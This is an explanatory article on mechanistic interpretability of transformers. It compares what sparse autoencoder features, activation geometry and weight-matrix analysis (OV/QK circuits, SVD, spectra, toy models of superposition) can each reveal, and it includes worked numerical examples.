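# Sparse Autoencoder Features and Geometric Analysis of Transformers: What Each Can Show

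## What is being compared: activations, weights and features

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the quantities inside a trained neural network to work out how the network produces its output. People design the network and the training procedure, but they don't choose what the network learns, and training produces millions or billions of unlabelled numbers. Attempts to interpret such numbers predate the term. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces them to 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread one concept over many units. The current programme took shape around 2020, when Chris Olah and colleagues described vision networks as understandable features joined by understandable algorithms, which they called circuits.

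Researchers have since looked for such structure in language models mainly in the pattern of activations (which internal units respond to which texts) and in geometry (the structure of the weight matrices and the shape of the space in which the activations lie). These two kinds of evidence support different conclusions.

### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a text and scores every token that might come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary typically holds tens of thousands of them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, which is small enough that one can follow every step with actual numbers.

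The text arrives as a row of tokens. For each token the model looks up a learned vector of 128 numbers. This vector is the first state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position from which every later step takes its input and to which it adds its output. An attention block comes next, with several heads working in parallel. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the basic job of a head as moving information from the stream at one position to the stream at another. For position i, the head gives every position j up to and including i a share Aᵢⱼ, and the shares add up to one. It multiplies each stream vector xⱼ by a matrix W_V, adds the results in proportion to the shares, and multiplies the sum by a matrix W_O:

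output at i = W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_V · xⱼ

The head computes the shares using two more matrices, W_Q and W_K. It multiplies xᵢ by W_Q and xⱼ by W_K, and the better the two resulting vectors match, the larger the share. So W_Q and W_K determine where the head takes information from, while W_V and W_O determine what information it takes and the form in which it is passed on.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream's 128 numbers by a matrix to get 512, sets the negative ones to zero (a ReLU), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get 128 numbers again, which it adds to the stream. The 512 numbers in the middle are the neurons. At the end of the model, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Larger models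 stack many layers; OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96. Most models also rescale the stream before each block, a step that analysts often fold into the neighbouring matrices.

The matrices in this account are the weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same for every text. The stream vectors, the shares, the neuron values and the logits are activations, which the model computes afresh for each input. (Many papers call the shares "attention weights", but they are activations like the rest.)

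A researcher can in principle inspect every weight in a model, but can only sample its activations. The two MLP matrices in the model of Bricken and colleagues hold 131,072 numbers in total. The same model produces 512,000 neuron values for a text of a thousand tokens and as many again for the next text of that length, so even the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used are only a sample. A fact about the weights, if someone can work it out, holds for every input, but a pattern found in the activations may not hold beyond the sampled texts.

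### Neurons that respond to several things

The obvious first step is to study individual neurons by running the model on a lot of text, collecting the passages where one neuron takes a high value, and seeing what they have in common. This sometimes works, but in language models it mostly doesn't. For example, one neuron in the small model of Bricken and colleagues fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to ask for a web page) and Korean text. In an older example, a single neuron in the vision network Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

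Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing monosemantic. When this polysemantic neuron is active, a researcher cannot tell from its value whether the model is processing Korean or a citation. The simplest kind of explanation, which describes the network in terms of its neurons, is therefore ambiguous at every step.

### Two hypotheses about features

If neurons are the wrong units, the right ones are usually called "features", a term with no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" would count as much as "cat" does. It could be any property that people understand, but this excludes properties not yet discovered, such as a chemical regularity that AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structure,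 might have learned. Or it could be a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. They used this last definition, though they admitted that it is slightly circular.

A second ambiguity, in the word "feature", causes more trouble in practice. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, like Bricken and colleagues before them, use it both for a property that the model represents and for a unit of the tool they use to search for such properties. That tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a very large set. Here, a feature is a property of the input that the model is thought to represent, and a learned feature is one unit of a trained SAE. A large part of the research problem is to find out whether learned features match features.

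Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features as directions in activation space. The 512 neuron values at one token are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed proportion among the neurons. According to the hypothesis, the activation vector is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. The features are added linearly, but each one may be a very complicated function of the text. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen".

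Elhage and colleagues gave a reason to expect networks to represent features as directions. Most of the arithmetic in a network is matrix multiplication, so if one layer represents a feature as a direction, a neuron in the next layer can respond to it in a single step.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form already has counterexamples, such as days of the week that lie on a circle, while the weak form is nearly impossible to refute. Even a test of a single feature can mislead, because the result depends on how the researcher defines the feature. Lee and colleagues give the example of a transformer trained on the moves of the board game Othello. Researchers first used simple linear classifiers to predict from its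 activations whether a square held a black or a white piece, and the classifiers were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. When the labels were changed to whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. The board state did have a linear representation, but researchers had missed it because of the first set of labels. Lee and colleagues find that much of the literature nonetheless assumes the hypothesis to justify its methods and does not test it. They counted 612 papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2025, up from five by the end of 2022.

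The superposition hypothesis is that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but if the angles need only be close to right angles, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension. Features stored this way interfere with each other. When one is present, its vector also points slightly along many other directions, as if those features were faintly present too. A network can tolerate this interference when features are rare. A person with a modest public profile probably turns up in fewer than one token in a million, so two such features seldom occur together. Operations like the ReLU can also remove the small errors.

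Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, since a network with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. But polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose four features never occur together, each is followed by a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only the first feature, the model predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the neuron that fires for two features because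 its loss is lower. A polysemantic neuron alone is therefore weak evidence for superposition.

### Firing patterns, point clouds and matrices

Researchers who go looking for features study three different objects.

The easiest thing to study is when a unit fires (a unit may be a neuron or a learned feature). Researchers run the model over a large body of text and label the unit by the passages that activate it, for example "text in Arabic script". The label describes what the unit responds to but does not show what the rest of the network does with it.

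Each token that passes through a layer produces one activation vector, and geometric analysis studies the angles, distances, clusters and curves formed by millions of these vectors. Not all of these properties are meaningful in every space. In an MLP layer, the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the axes of the space special. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because rotating the whole stream and correcting every matrix that reads from or writes to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A single coordinate of the stream therefore has no meaning of its own. Leaving the rescaling step aside, any invertible matrix works in place of the rotation, including ones that stretch the space and so change its angles and distances. Claims about geometry therefore depend on which versions of a space are treated as the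 same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) uses this choice to distinguish versions of the linear hypothesis, and concludes that what people call one hypothesis is a family of them.

The structure of the weight matrices has received less attention. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) lists the main earlier attempts: reading the raw entries, splitting matrices with standard methods such as the singular value decomposition, and translating weights into the vocabulary tokens they promote. Weights are worth studying because they perform the computation. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) describes activations as representing information, and weights as reading it, transforming it and writing it back. But a matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, and the matrix alone does not show which pieces matter on real text. Likewise,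 finding a feature in the activations does not show which weights produce it or use it.

The study of SAE features overlaps with geometric analysis. An SAE's dictionary is a set of directions, one for each learned feature, and researchers measure the angles between them. Templeton and colleagues found that the nearest neighbors of a learned feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, measured by direction, are learned features for other places in San Francisco. Bricken and colleagues multiplied the directions in their dictionary by the model's weights to see which output tokens each learned feature makes more likely. Reading weights also depends on activations because, as Elhage and colleagues observed in 2022, weights usually make sense only where they connect features that someone already understands.

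The main works come from one group at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and their authors overlap. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues showed how to read behaviour from the weights of transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. "Toy Models of Superposition" supplied the geometric theory behind SAEs in September 2022. Bricken and colleagues published their SAE for the one-layer model in October 2023. Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in May 2024, but posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026.

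### What would count as finding a part

All of this work raises the question of what would count as finding a part that the model itself uses. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are composed of features in some fundamental sense, or whether features are a convenient description that people apply afterwards. They took no side, although they thought that finding similar features in two separately trained models was a hint in favour of the first view.

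In a toy model, researchers can check the features they find against the true ones, because they put those features into the data themselves. This is why Elhage and colleagues could call superposition the "ground truth" of their toy networks. Claude 3 Sonnet has no known set of features to check against. Templeton and colleagues say that their training objective, which combines accuracy and sparsity, is a proxy for what they want, and that they don't know how they would recognise a good balance between the two. One worry is that an SAE could pick up regularities of the text from the activations, whether or not the model uses them.

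Published standards for a good decomposition differ widely. Bricken and colleagues ask that a person be able to say when each learned feature is active, that the feature's effects on later layers fit that description, and that the features together account for a good share of what the layer does. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights themselves into components. They ask that the components add up to the original weights, that only a few matter on any one input, that removing the others in any combination preserve the output, and that each component be simple.

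Bricken and colleagues' standard depends on human interpretation, while Bushnaq and colleagues' does not. A component could meet the second standard and still mean nothing to anyone, for example if it represented chemistry that AlphaFold had learned but people had not yet discovered. Learned features could also have clear meanings and strong effects without matching any identifiable part of the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues regard components that pass their tests as strong candidates for the mechanisms a network really uses, but note in a footnote that this assumes networks larger than toy models have such mechanisms at all.

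## Reading mechanisms directly from weight matrices

A single entry of W_V or W_O means little, because it connects to residual stream coordinates that have no inherent meaning. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by multiplying matrices until the rows and columns of the product both corresponded to tokens. The method is exact only without MLP blocks, so they used models that had none. They also ignored biases and treated position and the rescaling step separately.

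### A one-layer model as a sum of paths

Write token j as a vector tⱼ with a 1 in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. The embedding matrix W_E turns it into the first stream vector, xⱼ = W_E tⱼ. Add the output of each head h, apply the unembedding W_U, and multiply out:

logits at i = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ · (W_U W_Oʰ W_Vʰ W_E) · tⱼ

Each term is a path from tokens to logits. A model with 12 heads has 13 paths, one through each head and a direct path that skips the attention layer. The logits are the sum of these terms, so a researcher can study each one separately.

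The matrix in brackets is the head's OV circuit. Its entry in row c and column a is the amount by which the head raises the logit of token c when it gives its whole share to token a. The shares themselves depend on another product, the QK circuit, which scores how strongly the token at i attends to the token at j:

score(i, j) = tᵢᵀ · (W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E) · tⱼ

The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which gives the shares. These are the sizes in the models that Elhage and colleagues mostly used:

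| Matrix | Rows × columns |
|---|---|
| W_E | 768 × about 50,000 |
| W_Q, W_K, W_V (one head) | 64 × 768 |
| W_O (one head) | 768 × 64 |
| W_U | about 50,000 × 768 |
| QK circuit, OV circuit | about 50,000 × 50,000 |

Each circuit has about 2.5 billion entries, but the head's four matrices contain only 196,608 numbers. Each circuit factors through a 64-dimensional space, so its rank is at most 64.

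The direct path depends only on the current token, so it can only adjust bigram statistics, such as how often "Obama" follows "Barack". A head involves an earlier token (a), the current token (b) and a candidate for the next token (c). The QK circuit determines how much b attends to a, and the OV circuit determines how a affects the logit of c. Elhage and colleagues call the pattern "a … b c" a skip-trigram, and the one-layer model amounts to a table of bigrams plus tables of skip-trigrams. In one large entry, "Israel … K" raises the logit of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset".

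The tables also revealed errors that would be puzzling to someone who saw only the model's outputs. The effect of the earlier token a on the output c doesn't depend on the current token b, so a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such mistakes in the weights.

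They compared this understanding to knowing how to query a large database. The algorithm is understood, but nobody can keep billions of entries in mind. Single entries can also be misleading. For example, a head may have a weight of zero only because another head already performs the same function.

### The eigenvalue test for copying

A small example shows how to read an OV circuit. The vocabulary is "Anna", "Ben" and "ran", the residual stream has two dimensions, and the head has width one. The embeddings are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), in that order, and W_U is the transpose of W_E. W_V is the row vector (1, −1), and W_O is its transpose.

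When the head attends to "Anna", W_V gives 1 and W_O writes (1, −1) to the stream. The unembedding turns that into +1 for "Anna", −1 for "Ben" and 0 for "ran". Doing the same for the other two tokens fills in the circuit:

| Effect on the logit of | attending to "Anna" | attending to "Ben" | attending to "ran" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Anna" | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| "Ben" | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| "ran" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

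The head copies names by raising the logit of each name it attends to and lowering the other's. When it puts 0.8 of its attention on "Anna" and 0.2 on "Ben", it adds 0.6 to the logit for "Anna" and subtracts 0.6 from the logit for "Ben".

Nobody can check a table of 50,000 columns this way, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a single number that would detect copying. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor. A positive eigenvalue of an OV circuit means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, writes the test as

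copying score = Σᵢ λᵢ / Σᵢ |λᵢ|

The score runs from −1 to 1, and random matrices score near 0. In the example, the vector (1, −1, 0) becomes (2, −2, 0), so its eigenvalue is 2. The other eigenvalues are 0, so the score is 1. Elhage and colleagues used this test to classify 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as significantly copying, which matched what they found by inspecting the tables.

They also warned that the test can fail. Suppose a wider head's matrix has the columns (4, −2, 0), (3, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Its eigenvalues are 2, 1 and 0, so its score is perfect, but attending to "Ben", the second token, lowers that token's own logit by 1. A high score means that the head copies on average over certain combinations of tokens, not that it copies every token.

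Eigenvalues also don't always reveal what a head does. Adhikari trained a one-layer model with two heads on a simplified version of indirect object identification, a standard test. In the ordinary version, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The small model got every case right. One head's eigenvalues indicated plain copying, but half of the other head's were positive and half were complex with negative real parts. Adhikari worked out what each head contributed by looking at what the heads wrote on actual sequences. One head mostly raises both names, and the other mostly adds the difference between the right name and the wrong one, so the wrong name roughly cancels out.

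In one well-studied case, a reading of this kind held up in a model with MLPs. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, passing each token's embedding through the first MLP before computing the OV circuit. For 84.70 per cent of the vocabulary, the token's effect on its own logit was among the ten most negative in its column, so the head apparently suppresses whatever it attends to. Confirming this prediction required activations. On web text, in 78.24 per cent of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most.

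### Virtual weights and induction heads

With two layers, heads can build on each other. Since both layers use the same stream, multiplying a later component's input matrix by an earlier component's output matrix gives the effective connection between them, and Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. (Later researchers compute them between learned features, where interference becomes a problem.)

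A later head has three input matrices and so can use an earlier head's output in three places. In Q-composition the output changes what the later head looks for, in K-composition it changes what the head can find at each position, and in V-composition it changes what the head moves. Write W_OV for W_O W_V and W_QK for W_Qᵀ W_K. The score for K-composition is

‖W_QK · W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖)

where W_QK belongs to the later head, W_OV to the earlier one, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The other two scores replace W_QK with its transpose or with the later head's W_OV. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the value they would expect for random matrices. In the two-layer model that they took apart, the only large scores were for K-composition between one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token, and a few second-layer heads.

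They named these second-layer heads induction heads. Suppose "Dursley" splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and the text has reached a second "D". At the earlier "urs", the first-layer head wrote "the previous token was D" into the residual stream. The induction head at the second "D" uses this information to attend to "urs" and copy it, so the model predicts "urs" again. This mechanism doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, and the heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens.

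The account implies that an induction head's K-composition term, which matches tokens, and its OV circuit, which copies them, should both have mostly positive eigenvalues, and they did. This is better evidence than the composition scores alone, since a score can be large without positive eigenvalues.

The composition diagram was wrong because a bug in the team's matrix library had multiplied some matrices in the wrong order, which hid other connections. The corrected version still shows the previous-token link, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit is less simple than it had looked.

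Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) point out more basic problems with the score in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. A few directions with large weights can dominate it, and it changes when the same product is factored differently. They instead measure only how much the space one head writes to overlaps with the space another reads from. In GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation between the two measures is 0.84 to 0.89 over all pairs of heads, but only −0.25 to 0.19 among pairs in the top 3 per cent of either measure, which are the pairs a researcher would pick out as circuits. The overlap measure recovered more of the links known from work on indirect object identification, which favours it for that task at least.

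### Singular vectors as candidate features

The singular value decomposition (SVD) works on a single matrix and needs no tokens at either end. It writes any matrix as

W = Σₖ σₖ uₖ vₖᵀ

Each term of the singular value decomposition measures the input's component along vₖ, multiplies it by the singular value σₖ and writes the result along uₖ. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses each pair of vₖ and uₖ as the read and write directions of an attention head in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions.

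In 2022 researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, applied singular value decomposition to the OV and MLP matrices of GPT-2 medium. They multiplied the singular vectors by the unembedding and listed the tokens with the highest scores. In one late head, the top tokens for successive directions were words about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head had a direction with fire at one end and ice at the other. The researchers judged 70 to 80 per cent of the top 50 directions in the later layers interpretable, and found no interpretable directions in random matrices. Deleting the fire direction lowered the probability of "fire" more than deleting other directions did, but such deletions rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. The method had little success with QK circuits.

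Word lists show that many singular vectors are interpretable, but there is a mathematical reason to doubt that they are the model's features. The SVD of a rank-r matrix has exactly r terms, each giving one pair of directions, so a head of width 64 yields at most 64 pairs, however many features it handles.

The directions SVD finds are also orthogonal by construction. The first is the input direction that the matrix stretches most, the second is the most stretched direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Suppose a matrix detects two features with unit directions f and g, 60 degrees apart, and writes both back at equal strength, so that W = ffᵀ + ggᵀ. Its singular vectors point along f + g and f − g, with singular values 1.5 and 0.5, and neither matches a feature. If f and g were at right angles, both singular values would be 1, and any other orthogonal pair of directions in the same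 plane would be equally valid. SVD should do worst under superposition, where many feature directions are not orthogonal.

Reading a mechanism directly from the weights can still work when a head uses only a few features. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) added an attention head to a toy model of superposition whose true features were known. The model had 100 features in 50 dimensions, and they trained the head to respond to 20 pairs of features. After training, all 40 features in those pairs matched singular vectors of the QK matrix, because training had moved them to right angles with the rest. When the head needed more features than it had dimensions, some features shared singular vectors.

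For real models, Franco and colleagues had to test the idea indirectly. If features match singular vectors, a few terms of the SVD should account for most of a head's preference for one token over the others. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, one to four terms were typically enough for the heads involved in indirect object identification. The effect disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random, so low rank alone doesn't explain it. The important terms were often among those with the smallest singular values, so inspecting only the terms with the largest values can miss them. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that this test can't show that a singular vector matches a particular feature when the feature is unknown.

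Xue and Andrzejak's *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) applies the approach to the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models. It splits each matrix into pairs of directions, one for detecting and one for writing, and proposes these pairs as an alternative to SAEs that takes much less compute. The same limits on number and angle apply to them. Other researchers learn the pieces of a matrix by training instead of using SVD.

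### Summaries of whole matrices and whole models

Some researchers ignore the directions and study only the singular values, known together as the spectrum. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the spectra of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the spectrum that theory predicts for a random matrix. The trained matrices differ from the prediction among the largest singular values, as expected, but also among the smallest. In both ranges, the singular vectors overlap with the main directions of variation in the activations, so training has affected even the directions that the matrix barely stretches.

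Effective rank compresses the spectrum into one number. Divide each singular value by their sum to get proportions pᵢ, and then

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The number is 4 for four equal singular values, 1 for a single non-zero value, and about 1.75 for two values in the ratio 3 to 1. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) uses it to estimate how much compression will degrade a model.

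Effective rank also changes over training. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) defines it differently, as the smallest number of singular values whose squares add up to 99 per cent of the total. It fell from about 590 to between 550 and 575 over 30,000 training steps, in all 12 layers and all four kinds of attention matrix. Because the decline looks so similar everywhere, we can infer little from it about what any one head has learned.

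Effective rank can also change greatly while performance changes little. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) describes a training penalty that cut the mean effective rank of a 257-million-parameter model by a factor of 2.17, and validation loss rose by only 1.10 per cent.

A spectrum does not determine content. Flipping the sign of W_O in the three-token example makes the head suppress the names it used to copy. Its copying score goes from 1 to −1, but its singular values, and so its effective rank, stay the same.

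The local learning coefficient describes the whole model at once. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour. Start from trained parameters at a minimum of the loss and ask how much of the surrounding parameter space has a loss within ε of that minimum. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) gives the volume for small ε as approximately

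V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

where c and m are constants of the minimum and λ is the coefficient. With one parameter w and a loss of w², the width of the low-loss region shrinks like ε^(1/2), so λ is ½. With w⁴ the valley is flatter and λ is ¼. A lower coefficient means a more degenerate model, one with more freedom to change its parameters without hurting the loss.

Nobody can measure that volume directly in a model with millions of parameters. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) estimates the coefficient by taking many small, noisy steps around the trained parameters and recording how far the average loss rises above the starting loss. Since the loss is measured on text, the result depends on the data as well as the weights.

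During training, the coefficient changes direction or speed at recognisable moments. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) summarises earlier findings that many of these moments coincide with interpretable changes in a transformer's structure and behaviour, and that a refined version of the coefficient tracks how attention heads specialise. But Barez and colleagues note that researchers have matched such transitions to known events only after training, and have not yet predicted one. Researchers can use a change in the coefficient to decide when in training to look, but they still have to examine the heads to learn that, for example, induction has appeared.

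### The MLP obstacle

Elhage and colleagues could multiply an attention layer's weight matrices together because the layer is linear once its attention pattern is fixed. An MLP block applies a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, between its input matrix W_in and its output matrix W_out, so the two do not combine into one matrix that holds for every input. MLP layers contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so attention circuits can explain less than the remaining third of the model.

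In a one-layer model with an MLP, products of weight matrices can still be used to study what affects each neuron and what it affects, despite the nonlinearity. W_in W_E shows how much each current token excites a neuron, W_in W_OV W_E does the same for tokens that reach it through a head, and W_U W_out gives the neuron's effect on the logits. These products would describe an algorithm if each neuron represented one thing. Elhage and colleagues had difficulty finding such neurons, except about 5 per cent of the way through a model, where neurons often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Elsewhere they had the exact weights into and out of neurons they could not interpret, and they suspected that superposition was the reason.

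## Toy models in which the true features are known

That suspicion is hard to check in a language model, whose true features are unknown, so in 2022 Elhage and colleagues invented a set of features and trained small networks to store them.

### The model and its data

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

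h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here h plays the part of a real layer's activations, and x the part of a much larger imaginary layer with one neuron per feature. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stores feature i. Multiplying out shows what the network reads back for that feature:

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

The first term is the feature's own value, and the sum is interference from the other features. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ that the researchers choose for each feature:

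L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The loss of a linear model has roughly the form

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum falls as the model represents more features, but the second rises with any overlap between them, positive or negative. The best linear model stores the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest. With a ReLU, when only feature i is active and has size 1, its interference with feature j adds Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)² to the loss. This term is zero if the overlap is negative, or if it is small enough for a negative bias to cancel it.

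In one experiment, networks were trained to represent 20 features in 5 dimensions, with each feature 30 per cent less important than the one before. When every feature was always active, the ReLU network stored only the five most important. On sparser data it began to store extra features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, starting with the less important ones. On the sparsest data it put all the features in superposition.

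### The phase change

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance r, each is active with probability p = 1 − S, and there is no bias. Elhage and colleagues compared three settings of W: (1, 0) drops the second feature, (0, 1) drops the first, and (1, −1) stores both in opposite directions.

Dropping the second feature costs rp/3 on average, because the mean square of a random value between 0 and 1 is 1/3. The opposite pair costs nothing when only one feature is active. When both are active, each reading is wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose mean square is 1/6, so the average cost is p²(1 + r)/6. The opposite pair therefore beats dropping the second feature when

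p < 2r / (1 + r)

If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, storing it lowers the loss only when p is below about 0.18. At that point the two loss curves cross and the best W jumps from (1, 0) to (1, −1), which is the phase change. The trained networks showed it too, although the boundaries were blurred in places.

Researchers elsewhere replicated these results in comments published with the paper, and two of them added qualifications. Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the two-feature case without a bias and found another solution, with W close to (0.71, 0.71), when both features are common and important. A network with these weights outputs a blend of the two features. McGrath also found that one of the transitions is smooth. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that the diagrams look quite different with other activation functions,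 so the exact thresholds should not be applied to real models.

Large networks behave less abruptly as a whole. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same model on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks the features split into two groups, one stored and one almost absent, even though all of them were statistically identical. As the width grew, the stored share rose continuously until it reached 100 per cent at a critical width of order

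m* ~ E · ln(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features. For this experiment the expression gives about 265, to be multiplied by a constant of order one. Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from missing features, and extra width helps little. Well above it, the loss comes from interference and falls in proportion to 1/m.

### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues also measured how much room each feature gets. They defined the dimensionality of feature i as

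Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes i itself. A feature with a dimension of its own scores 1, and one that the network ignores scores 0. They then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The scores might have spread out evenly, but they clustered at a few fractions, each of which belongs to a regular shape:

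| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem in physics, which is to place electrons on a sphere as far apart as possible. The network divides its space into small subspaces at right angles and puts one shape in each, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its own shape. This construction is called a tegum product. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent proof that tegum products of suitably symmetric groups optimise feature dimensionality.

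Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly a quirk of their toy model, and later theory gives that some support. For the case where many features are active at once, Guo and colleagues predicted the loss quite well by treating the overlaps between features as random noise, without using polytopes.

### The pentagon, worked through

Place five equally important features at the corners of a regular pentagon in two dimensions. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with cosine 0.309, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with cosine −0.809. We want a single active feature of size 1 to come back as exactly 1, which requires ‖Wᵢ‖² + b = 1. Its neighbours should come back as exactly 0, which requires 0.309 ‖Wᵢ‖² + b = 0. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

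‖Wᵢ‖² = 1 / (1 − 0.309) = 1.447 and b = −0.447

Neighbours then overlap by 0.309 × 1.447 = 0.447, and non-neighbours by −0.809 × 1.447 = −1.171. With the features numbered in order around the pentagon, the network reads back these values:

| Active, each with size 1 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
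| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows the worst kind of error, in which both active features disappear and an inactive one appears. Feature 1 gets 1.447 from itself, −1.171 from feature 3 and −0.447 from the bias, which adds up to −0.171, and the ReLU turns that into 0. The same happens to feature 3. Feature 2 lies between them and gets 0.447 from each, so its output is 0.447 after the bias. In the last row, the five directions cancel out.

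Changing the bias would not solve this. Feature 2 needs a bias of −0.894 or lower to keep its output at zero when both its neighbours are active, but a bias above −0.276 to make its output positive when it is active together with a non-neighbour. Ivanitskiy and colleagues turned this kind of conflict into a general test for any W, assuming that features are simply on or off and that the network only has to give positive outputs for exactly the active features. The pentagon passes this test when one feature is active but fails it when two are.

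The same cosines give each feature's dimensionality, D. Its denominator is 1.447 × (1 + 2 × 0.309² + 2 × 0.809²) = 1.447 × 2.5. The 1.447 cancels with the numerator, so D = 1/2.5 = 2/5, and the five features together take up exactly two dimensions.

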